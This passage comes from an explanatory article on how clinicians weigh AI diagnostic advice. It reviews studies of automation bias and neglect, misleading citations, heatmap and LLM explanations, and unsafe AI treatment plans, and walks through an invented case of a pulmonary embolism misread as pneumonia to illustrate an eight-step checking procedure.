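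Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the questions a second time, because the study had no comparison group that did so without AI. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. It might do worse on questions that its library doesn't cover.

### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

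The physicians' opinion of the citations strongly affected whether they followed CORA. This helped when CORA was right and did harm when it was wrong.

| The physician's view of the citations | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| None supports it | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When physicians thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. None of those citations can have shown that the wrong answer was correct. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage may concern the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. A textbook paragraph about rosacea, for instance, looks relevant to any question about rosacea.

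The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support for its answer and on 65.8% of those where they did not. A physician who has learned that supported answers are usually right will reasonably trust the next one more, which makes it dangerous when a supported answer is wrong.

Based on the same figures, the citations appear to have changed how readily physicians switched more than how well they chose. When physicians saw support, they gave up their first answer for about 77% of the good advice, but they also gave up a right answer for about 65% of the bad advice. When they saw no support, they were too reluctant to switch and rejected 33 of 50 correct answers.

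These results are imprecise, since the 34.8% is based on 23 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of 17.2% to 52.6%. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been more inclined to see support for it, so trust in the answer could partly explain why the citation seemed good. Still, displaying sources is a common remedy for LLM errors, and this experiment gives good reason to test whether it works before relying on it.

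### The cost of ignoring good advice

In Chanda's experiment, physicians lost 17 right answers by following bad AI advice and missed 61 by not following good advice. The second problem, automation neglect, means giving correct AI advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. It gets less attention than the first, automation bias, perhaps because a doctor who ignores a computer and gets the diagnosis wrong seems to have made an ordinary mistake.

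The lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues shows the same pattern with a more accurate tool. The AI was rarely wrong, but the published counts suggest a RAIR of only about 60%. This figure is approximate because pathologists did their unaided reading in a separate session and may not have remembered it.

A clinician can't raise their RAIR just by deciding to, because they don't know when they make a diagnosis whether the AI's advice is good. If they accept more of its advice, they will normally accept more bad advice too. To accept more good advice without accepting more bad advice, they need extra information about the case or about where the tool tends to fail.

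### Why radiologists did not gain from a better reader

The most detailed study of automation neglect is an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked the radiologists to estimate the probability of various findings on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. A panel of five experienced chest radiologists set the standard for judging their answers.

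The AI was closer to that standard than 78% of the radiologists were. The participants had seen its past results and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those surveyed thought it was inaccurate. Seeing its predictions reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not improve their average accuracy.

This average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI confidently ruled out a finding and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced it for those who had been correctly confident that nothing was there.

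To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information. Their model uses odds, which are another way of expressing probability: a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. In simplified form, it looks like this:

log of final odds = b × (log of the strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log of the radiologist's own odds)

In the model, b is the weight a radiologist gives to the AI's prediction, and d is the weight they give to their own opinion. Both are 1 for someone who combines the evidence correctly. The model defines automation bias as b being larger than d, and automation neglect as b being smaller. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists showed automation neglect, giving the AI far less weight than their own opinion.

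Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an opacity. The AI then gives a result that is eight times as common in patients with an opacity as in those without one, and this evidence is entirely new to the radiologist. The odds should rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist reaches only 34%.

Neglect of this kind wastes information, but it can't explain why some radiologists did worse with AI advice. A radiologist who adjusts an estimate in the right direction, but too little, still ends up closer to the truth. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that AI advice would still improve decisions if neglect were the only mistake.

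They also found a mistake they call signal dependence neglect. The radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might see a faint shadow and put the probability of an opacity at 50%, while the AI gives 40%. Most patients score lower than that, so the AI's score by itself is evidence of an opacity, and the radiologist raises the estimate. But the AI assessed the same shadow and gave it a slightly lower probability, so the estimate should probably stay where it is or fall.

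The radiologists' answers fit this explanation. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although they should have lowered them. A model that included both mistakes reproduced this pattern, but a model with neglect alone did not.

Urging radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore solve only part of the problem. They would also need to know how much of its prediction reflects information they have already considered, which is difficult to judge because they received only a probability.

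Clinical history, which the AI had no access to, did improve accuracy, reducing the average error by 4.0%. This supports the common argument that clinicians know useful things the AI doesn't, but in this experiment they could not combine that knowledge well with the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it would be better to assign most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI.

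The conclusion calls for some caution because the algorithm dates from 2019 and agreement with five experts does not prove that a disease was present. The radiologists also varied, and 48% of them improved with the AI. A hospital could do better by learning which of its staff benefit than by treating them all as average.

### From GPT-4 to newer language models

The first well-known trial of an LLM as a diagnostic aid had a similarly disappointing result. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians up to six written cases at the end of 2023. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and the others had only the usual sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher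 than the physicians who didn't have it.

The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped so little, although many people concluded that the doctors had been too proud to listen. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause. The physicians had to decide what to ask the chatbot, so some may never have obtained the advice GPT-4 gave when the researchers wrote the prompt. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory, and its confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points.

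Doctors sometimes change their minds after advice from AI. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with possible heart trouble, then let them revise their answers after advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the group that saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% in the group that saw a Black female patient. However, all the questions concerned one case, and GPT-4 had received a written description of an abnormality that the physicians had to spot themselves on a heart tracing.

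Later trials of LLM advice have mostly found a benefit. The same review describes a trial of 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that these physicians did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone, and neither did those in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that varied whether the doctor or the AI gave an opinion first.

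The gains can be larger with a newer model and rare diseases. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) reports that 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among mid-career physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior ones. Few doctors know many rare diseases well, so W was probably large. Part of the rise may have come from seeing the same cases a second time.

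### Thirteen family doctors and 260 virtual patients

A written case gives the doctor all the relevant facts at once, whereas in a real consultation the doctor has to ask for them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) came closer to a real consultation by having 13 family doctors from Madrid speak with virtual patients played by an LLM. Each doctor held 20 consultations, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases.

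In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. Its only input was what the doctor and patient had said. The doctor then submitted up to three diagnoses.

After statistical adjustment, doctors included the right diagnosis among their possibilities in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The difference was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). They ranked the right diagnosis first in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistant helped doctors think of the right diagnosis, but it is less clear that it helped them rank it first.

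When the AI assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis. When the assistant ran in the background, 38.8% of the doctors made the same error without seeing its suggestion. So most of the agreement with wrong advice would probably have occurred anyway. The remaining 17 percentage points may be automation bias, but the confidence interval, from −2.7 to 36.8, includes zero.

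The benefit seemed to depend on how hard the case was. With the assistant, doctors did 43.9 points better in the hardest quarter of cases and 7.7 points worse in the easiest quarter. This is plausible because a doctor who is nearly always right has little to gain from advice and more to lose. But the researchers defined hard cases as those that the unassisted doctors tended to get wrong. If a few doctors missed a case through bad luck, it would count as hard, and the better results of the next few doctors would look like a benefit of AI.

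The comparison also favored the assistant because doctors could not look anything up or ask a colleague in either condition, so those without AI had less help than they would have at work. The paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its authors' affiliations. It found no clear difference in performance between the AI alone and the doctors, whether or not the doctors had its help, but a study of 13 doctors could easily have missed one.

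### What the meta-analyses find

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, show fairly consistently that AI makes clinicians more accurate, but that a clinician with AI is seldom more accurate than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) pools 15 studies with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Assistance improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, this would put an average physician ahead of about 58% of unassisted colleagues. The studies appeared no later than June 2025, so the estimate mostly reflects models that newer ones have since surpassed.

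*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combined 23 studies. Clinicians alone had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 82%, compared with 79% and 87% for clinicians with AI. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the studies covered several cancers and types of scan. Even so, the rise in both figures is encouraging, because specificity should have fallen if AI had only made clinicians more willing to report a cancer.

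Fewer studies include the AI working alone, which is the harder comparison. Qian (2026) reports in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* that Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, according to the abstract reproduced in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. This may be because juniors make more errors that an AI could correct, which makes their W in the formula larger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone, and called the evidence highly uncertain.

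In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial from 2026, students with an LLM were more accurate than both the students without it and the LLM by itself. Experienced physicians often don't achieve this. The students may have accepted more of the good advice while still catching a few errors, but the result alone can't confirm that explanation.

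The design of the experiments may also make teams look worse than they could be. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies from many fields, in which people working with AI did no better on average than the better of the two alone. It argues that this result reflects too little attention to human learning. In the dermatology experiment, for example, physicians answered 16 questions without ever being told whether CORA had been right. A radiologist who regularly learns the results of biopsies has a better chance of discovering when to trust a tool, though experience with a reliable tool can also make people complacent.

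Pooling such different experiments has limits. Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* and found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently. One study may count a diagnosis as correct if it appears anywhere on a list of three, while another scores the reasoning behind it.

### Patient outcomes and facts from the bedside

None of these experiments measured whether patients became healthier. The participants did not treat patients, and a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better care. In LungIMPACT, for example, flagging X-rays sped up the reports but did not lead to earlier CT scans.

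The formula also treats every error as equally serious. In the dermatology experiment, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and made 23 right ones wrong, so their changes did more good than harm unless a spoiled answer did nearly five times as much harm as a corrected one prevented. That could happen if the corrected answers mostly concerned mild rashes and the spoiled ones included melanomas, and a count of right answers can't rule it out.

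More importantly, written cases leave out what a doctor learns from seeing the patient. In an exam question, the physician and the AI read the same text, and whoever wrote it has already decided which facts matter. In a clinic, the doctor may notice that a patient is breathless after walking from the waiting room, or hesitates when asked about alcohol. If nobody enters these observations into the AI, only the doctor can use them. They should increase R, the number of cases where only the clinician is right, and give the clinician a sound reason to reject the AI's answer. Experiments on written cases may therefore underestimate what the clinician adds.

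They may overestimate the pair's accuracy for a related reason. A doctor who forgets to ask about weight loss will give the AI an incomplete history, and then both may miss a cancer. Cusacovich and colleagues partly accounted for this by giving the AI only the information the doctor had obtained. But their virtual patients showed no pain or anxiety and could not be physically examined, and doctors who requested physical findings received clear answers. In practice, a doctor has to feel for an enlarged liver and may not be sure it is there.

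## How a clinician can check an AI recommendation

A doctor who has examined a patient often has information that the software lacks, but needs a method for using it to check the software's answer. One reasonable procedure has eight steps. Researchers have tested parts of it, though apparently not the whole sequence, and several steps are based mainly on professional judgement.

| Step | What supports it |
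|---|---|
| 1. Form a provisional judgement | Experiments, with mixed results |
| 2. Check that someone validated the tool for this kind of patient and use | Good evidence that accuracy varies between settings |
| 3. Check the inputs | Professional judgement |
| 4. Convert the output into a probability for this patient | Arithmetic, if the estimate of prevalence is sound |
| 5. Look for findings that contradict the output | One small experiment, which found more checking but no clear gain in accuracy |
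| 6. Open the cited sources | Professional judgement, plus evidence that citations can mislead |
| 7. Decide what to do about disagreement | Professional judgement |
| 8. Record the reasons | Professional judgement and WHO advice |

A hospital or practice can do the second step and most of the fourth once for each tool. The other steps take a few minutes per patient, so clinicians will probably have to save the full procedure for decisions where a mistake could do serious harm.

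### A patient with chest pain

In an invented example, a woman of 52 has been breathless for two days. She has a sharp pain on the right side when she breathes in and has coughed up a little blood. Her GP types up the findings, and an AI tool reads them along with her health record. It returns "probable pneumonia", recommends antibiotics and a review in 48 hours, and cites three passages from medical sources.

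The answer is wrong, although it is plausible because pneumonia can cause all of these symptoms. She has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lung. Antibiotics won't treat the clot, and waiting 48 hours could kill her.

### Steps 1 to 3: before weighing the answer

Before opening the AI panel, the GP writes down a provisional judgement that the patient has pneumonia or a clot, or possibly a strained muscle. This takes less than a minute, offers some protection against anchoring, and gives the GP something to compare with the software's answer.

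Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice doesn't fully protect a clinician from being misled by it. Every physician in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues answered first, and some still switched from right answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice. Early advice may also have benefits. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had.

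Next, the GP finds out how the developer validated the tool. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting a clinical AI tool, including "Were patients like mine studied?" Here the answer is no, because the developer tested the tool in hospital emergency departments, where 20% of the patients had pneumonia, and never in general practice.

The same guide recommends asking what outcome the model predicts and how the developer defined that outcome. This tool predicts whether hospital doctors will record a patient as having pneumonia. If doctors sometimes mistook a clot for pneumonia in the training records, the developer has trained the tool to repeat their mistake.

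Good laboratory results are a poor substitute for testing an AI model on patients like those it will be used for. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a model that had done well on its laboratory test images. On 21 sets of arm and hand X-rays from an Australian hospital, it was right about only 12 (57.1%). The WHO's 2021 guidance, in the ITU edition, recommends testing every algorithm where it will be used, with enough patients to reveal differences by race, ethnicity, gender and age.

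The third step is to check what information went into the software. The GP finds that the patient's temperature was 36.8°C but was mistyped in the record as 38.6°C, which wrongly indicates a fever. Her broken ankle was also in a cast until last week, which raises her risk of a clot, but the letter about it is in her record as a scanned image, which the software can't read.

This step matters because even an excellent tool can give a wrong answer if someone enters the wrong facts, though no experiment here tests how many mistakes it would prevent. With a chatbot, the equivalent check is to reread the description of the patient for errors and omissions.

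### Step 4: from a flag to a probability

The fourth step is to work out how likely a patient flagged by the tool is to have the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it varies with prevalence.

Suppose the tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% for pneumonia. It flags 90% of the people who have pneumonia and 10% of those who don't. At the emergency departments, 20% of patients had pneumonia. Among the GP's patients with a cough, chest pain or breathlessness, suppose the figure is 1%. For 1,000 patients in each place:

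| | General practice (1%) | Emergency department (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 10 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 9 | 180 |
| Patients without pneumonia | 990 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 99 | 80 |
| All flagged patients | 108 | 260 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 ÷ 108 = 8% | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% |

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

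The calculation is quicker with odds. A flag from this tool is nine times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of pneumonia by nine. The odds go from 1:99 to 9:99 in general practice, a probability of about 8%, and from 1:4 to 9:4 in the emergency department, or about 69%.

So "probable pneumonia" is a fair description of a flag in the emergency department but a misleading one in general practice, even if the tool is equally sensitive and specific in both. Unflagged patients are also less likely to have pneumonia in general practice (about 0.1%) than in the emergency department (2.7%).

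The GP may know the prevalence only roughly, but even a rough estimate is useful. If 3% of these patients had pneumonia instead of 1%, the positive predictive value would be 22%, still far below 69%.

The 8% is also an average for all flagged patients, and the GP should adjust it for facts the software didn't have. Adjusting it for the cough and the pain would largely count them twice, because the software has already used them. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made a similar mistake when they treated the AI's opinion of an X-ray as independent of their own. The software also used a fever the patient doesn't have, so 8% is probably too high.

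A percentage on the screen often describes the model's confidence rather than the patient's chance of having the disease. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, the model gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence. A chatbot may have no published sensitivity or specificity for the disease, and then the clinician has only a rough idea of how common the disease is and how reliable the chatbot tends to be to work from.

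The GP can't ignore the flag even if the probability is low, because the patient is still much more likely to have pneumonia than an average patient in the practice. But if 92 of every 100 flagged patients have something else, the GP has good reason to keep looking for another cause.

### Steps 5 and 6: contrary findings and sources

The GP now asks what should be different if the AI is wrong. Pneumonia would usually cause a fever, and the GP might hear crackles in the lung. This patient has neither, but that doesn't rule out pneumonia. The GP therefore also looks for signs of the main alternative and finds that the patient's left calf is swollen and tender. A clot in the leg could explain both the calf symptoms and the chest pain.

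An eye-tracking experiment offers some support for designing software that encourages this kind of search. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung. The AI advice was wrong for six of them. Half the participants could open a card with instructions on which region of the X-ray to inspect and what to look for.

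When the advice was wrong, people with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, and people without it 6.0 times. They also looked at the image for longer, 5.1 seconds compared with 4.3 for the others. They rejected the wrong advice in 56.5% of cases, compared with 51.2% without the card, but Han and colleagues did not treat this as evidence of better diagnosis. Looking at an X-ray for longer can also be a sign of uncertainty.

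For the sixth step, the GP opens the three passages that the software cited. One lists the symptoms of pneumonia, another gives antibiotic doses, and the third recommends a review after 48 hours. All three are genuine and accurate, but none explains how to tell pneumonia from a clot. The GP can test each passage by asking whether it would be just as true if the patient had a clot. If so, it can't settle the diagnosis, however relevant it looks. The dermatology experiment found that a citation that seems to support a wrong answer makes physicians more likely to accept it.

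### Steps 7 and 8: disagreement and the record

The GP now thinks a clot is more likely than pneumonia. A clinician who disagrees with the software can follow it, overrule it, or get more evidence from a test or a colleague. The best choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Wrongly suspecting a clot would send the patient to hospital unnecessarily, perhaps for a scan, but wrongly accepting the diagnosis of pneumonia could kill her. The GP sends her to hospital at once, and a scan shows the clot.

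The same steps should also be able to persuade a clinician to accept a recommendation they doubted. If the software had suggested a clot and the GP had suspected pneumonia, the swollen calf should have persuaded the GP to follow the software. A clinician who checks only the answers they dislike will keep rejecting good advice.

A clinician's general attitude to AI is a poor guide when checking a recommendation. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians' attitudes to AI affected whether they accepted its recommendations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed doubts about AI advice but relied on it anyway.

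Finally, the GP writes a short note: "Software suggested pneumonia. Temperature entered wrongly, recent cast not included. Swollen left calf. Sent to hospital with suspected clot." The hospital doctor can see why the GP rejected the suggestion, and the practice can check whether the same fault affected other patients. The WHO's 2021 guidance similarly asks health-care providers to state why AI is appropriate in a particular situation. A note is also sensible when the GP follows the software, at least for serious decisions, because otherwise the practice will learn only about the errors that somebody caught.

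### Why explanations help less than expected

Explanations were supposed to help clinicians check an AI recommendation by letting them spot bad reasons and reject the answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the researchers used models they had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most affected the model's prediction.

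Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little or not at all, and they did not reverse the loss of accuracy that the biased models caused.

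One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age. Clinicians who saw a bright patch over a bone had to work out what it meant and then realise that bone density is no evidence of pneumonia, which many apparently failed to do.

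The experiment took place in 2022 and early 2023, so its figures are weak evidence about current models. But heatmaps also caused problems in the study by Rainey and colleagues of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant judged up to three sets of X-rays, first without help, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and confidence level. For X-rays that showed an abnormality, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis.

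After seeing the heatmap, students changed their minds in 23.5% of responses and qualified radiographers in 14.3%. After seeing the diagnosis, students did so in 32.7% and radiographers in 19.3%. When the AI was wrong, its feedback lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the radiographers' by 4.3. These results are rough, because many participants looked at the X-rays on mobile phones, and because everyone saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, so the study can't separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the order.

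Written explanations from LLMs have had better results. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

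Some of Spitzer and colleagues' figures conflict with their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis far less often with the reasoning (30.4%) than with the list of five (80.0%), but about as often as with the simpler output (30.6%), which gave almost no explanation. When the diagnosis was right, they accepted it 94.0% of the time with flawed reasoning and 90.8% with sound reasoning, so the quality of the reasoning seems to have made little difference.

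Part of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning and in 75% with the simpler output. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference, but not when they looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong. Few cases remained in that comparison, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

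Other research also suggests that explanations do more to change clinicians' trust in AI than to improve their judgement. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give AI advice without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained significant errors.

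One likely reason is that checking an explanation properly takes effort. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) attributes the problem to mental shortcuts, with people often taking the presence of an explanation as a sign that the answer is good instead of analysing the explanation. An LLM's account of its reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the answer, so even a careful reader can end up checking reasoning the model didn't use.

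The design of the explanation still matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better when the explanation pointed to features of the image than when it compared the image with typical examples. The evidence card tested by Han and colleagues works in a similar way. Such explanations give clinicians something in the patient's own images to inspect and reject.

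### Why the WHO puts validation first

In 2021, before most of these experiments, the WHO's expert group said that validation may matter more than explanation. In the ITU edition of the guidance, the group argues that a clinician should trust a tool because there is reliable evidence that it is more accurate than the alternatives, and that an explanation can't replace that evidence.

The group added that explanations can encourage misuse. A model learns which facts tend to occur together, and these may have no causal connection. No doctor would think that a chest drain causes a collapsed lung, but a doctor might mistake a less obvious association for a medical discovery and use the tool for a decision that nobody had tested it for. The group also worried that requiring an explanation for every decision would keep some of the most accurate tools out of use.

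Jabbour's experiment supports this argument. Heatmaps did not alert clinicians to the model that predicted pneumonia in older patients, but a validation study that reported accuracy by age would probably have exposed the flaw before any clinician used the model.

However, validation can't reveal a fault in a single case. In the invented example, the GP learned from it that the developer had tested the tool on a different group of patients, but found the false fever only by checking the inputs. A list of inputs is much easier to check than a heatmap or a chain of reasoning, because the GP can compare it with the patient. The expert group still wanted AI to be explainable as far as possible.

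### A right diagnosis with an unsafe plan

Suppose the GP corrects the temperature, adds the broken ankle and runs the software again. It now returns "probable pulmonary embolism" but still recommends a review in 48 hours. The diagnosis is right, but a GP who checks only that will accept a plan that could kill the patient.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* that this kind of failure is common. They presented 300 cases in stages to seven AI systems, which had to recommend tests, treatments and next steps using only the information available at each stage. Most cases came from heart patients at two hospitals, one in China and one in the United States, and the rest were written cases from several specialties. Physicians and other people with clinical backgrounds then rated a sample of the decisions for potential harm.

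For the Chinese hospital, 55.2% of the replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm (95% confidence interval 42.9% to 66.9%). The figure was 76.2% for the American hospital and 39.6% for the written cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models in the study, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its replays of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of the replays with an acceptable diagnosis included a potentially harmful decision.

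The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action, which gives the clinician nothing on the screen to question. One remedy is to have the clinician add anything that must happen today to the likely diagnoses written down in the first step of the procedure. The clinician can then compare that list with the software's plan and check the tests, treatment and timing separately. This is a sensible inference from the results, but the study didn't test it.

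Chen and colleagues also examined what happens when someone tells the software that it has made a mistake. They took 150 errors and continued each case with different kinds of feedback:

| Result | "Rejected, reconsider" | Correction with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The system fixed the original error | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| A new, unrelated and potentially harmful problem appeared within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

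A clinician who asks an AI system to try again should explain what was wrong and then check the whole new answer. The corrections themselves rarely introduced a risk, but the systems seem to have kept using them after new test results had made them out of date.

No patient in the study received the recommended care, and potential harm is a matter of opinion. When ten raters judged the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was only slightly better than chance. The study also evaluated only AI systems, so it doesn't show how often doctors would have made potentially harmful decisions in the same cases.

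Doctors don't always remove the dangerous parts of a plan before they reach the patient. Chen and colleagues cite a real deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical documentation.

### Teaching clinicians to appraise AI

A general course on AI may not be enough to teach clinicians these steps. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians with 20 hours of AI training were still less accurate when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

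*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that gives some idea of what makes checking an AI recommendation difficult. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, 185 second-year medical students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for the rest. The students who had done badly at first improved the most.

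The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both reported more influence than those whose accuracy didn't change. They could tell that the AI had changed their answers, but apparently couldn't tell whether the change was for the better. So asking clinicians whether they found an AI tool helpful is a poor way to find out whether they are using it well.

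Hayden and colleagues recommend combining lectures with practice cases and a discussion led by a teacher. The discussion is probably the most important part, because a student who has moved from a right answer to a wrong one needs someone to point out the change. Practice cases could include mistyped data, a tool from an unsuitable setting, and a right diagnosis with a dangerous plan, so that students have to find different kinds of error. The exercise used one case and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether this kind of teaching makes students better at checking AI.

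## How the order and display of AI advice affect checking

A GP who writes down a diagnosis before opening the AI panel relies on self-discipline. Developers can build that step into the software instead, and hospitals can choose when the advice appears, what appears beside it and whether it appears at all.

| Design | What the clinician sees, and when | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| AI as first opinion | Advice before forming a view | Overlooking a diagnosis |
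| AI as second opinion | Advice after giving an answer | Anchoring on the AI's answer |
| Warning | Advice with a rating of how reliable it is | Trusting weak advice as much as strong advice |
| Forced reflection | Advice only after an answer, a wait or a request | Accepting advice without thinking |
| Selective display | Advice only when the AI is confident | Following advice that is likely to be wrong |
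| Allocation | A case that the AI has assigned to one reader or two | Spending readers' time where it helps least |

Most of the evidence on these designs comes from experiments with written cases or recordings. The exception is allocation, which Swedish researchers tested on about 106,000 women.

### AI as a first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, preprint 2025, npj Digital Medicine 2026) compared the two orders. Seventy US physicians, nearly all internal medicine specialists, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had given special instructions.

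Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary sources such as Google and medical reference sites, and then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The system returned its own analysis and a table comparing the two opinions, with their points of disagreement and a critique of each diagnosis. Physicians could question the AI before submitting a final answer.

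| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

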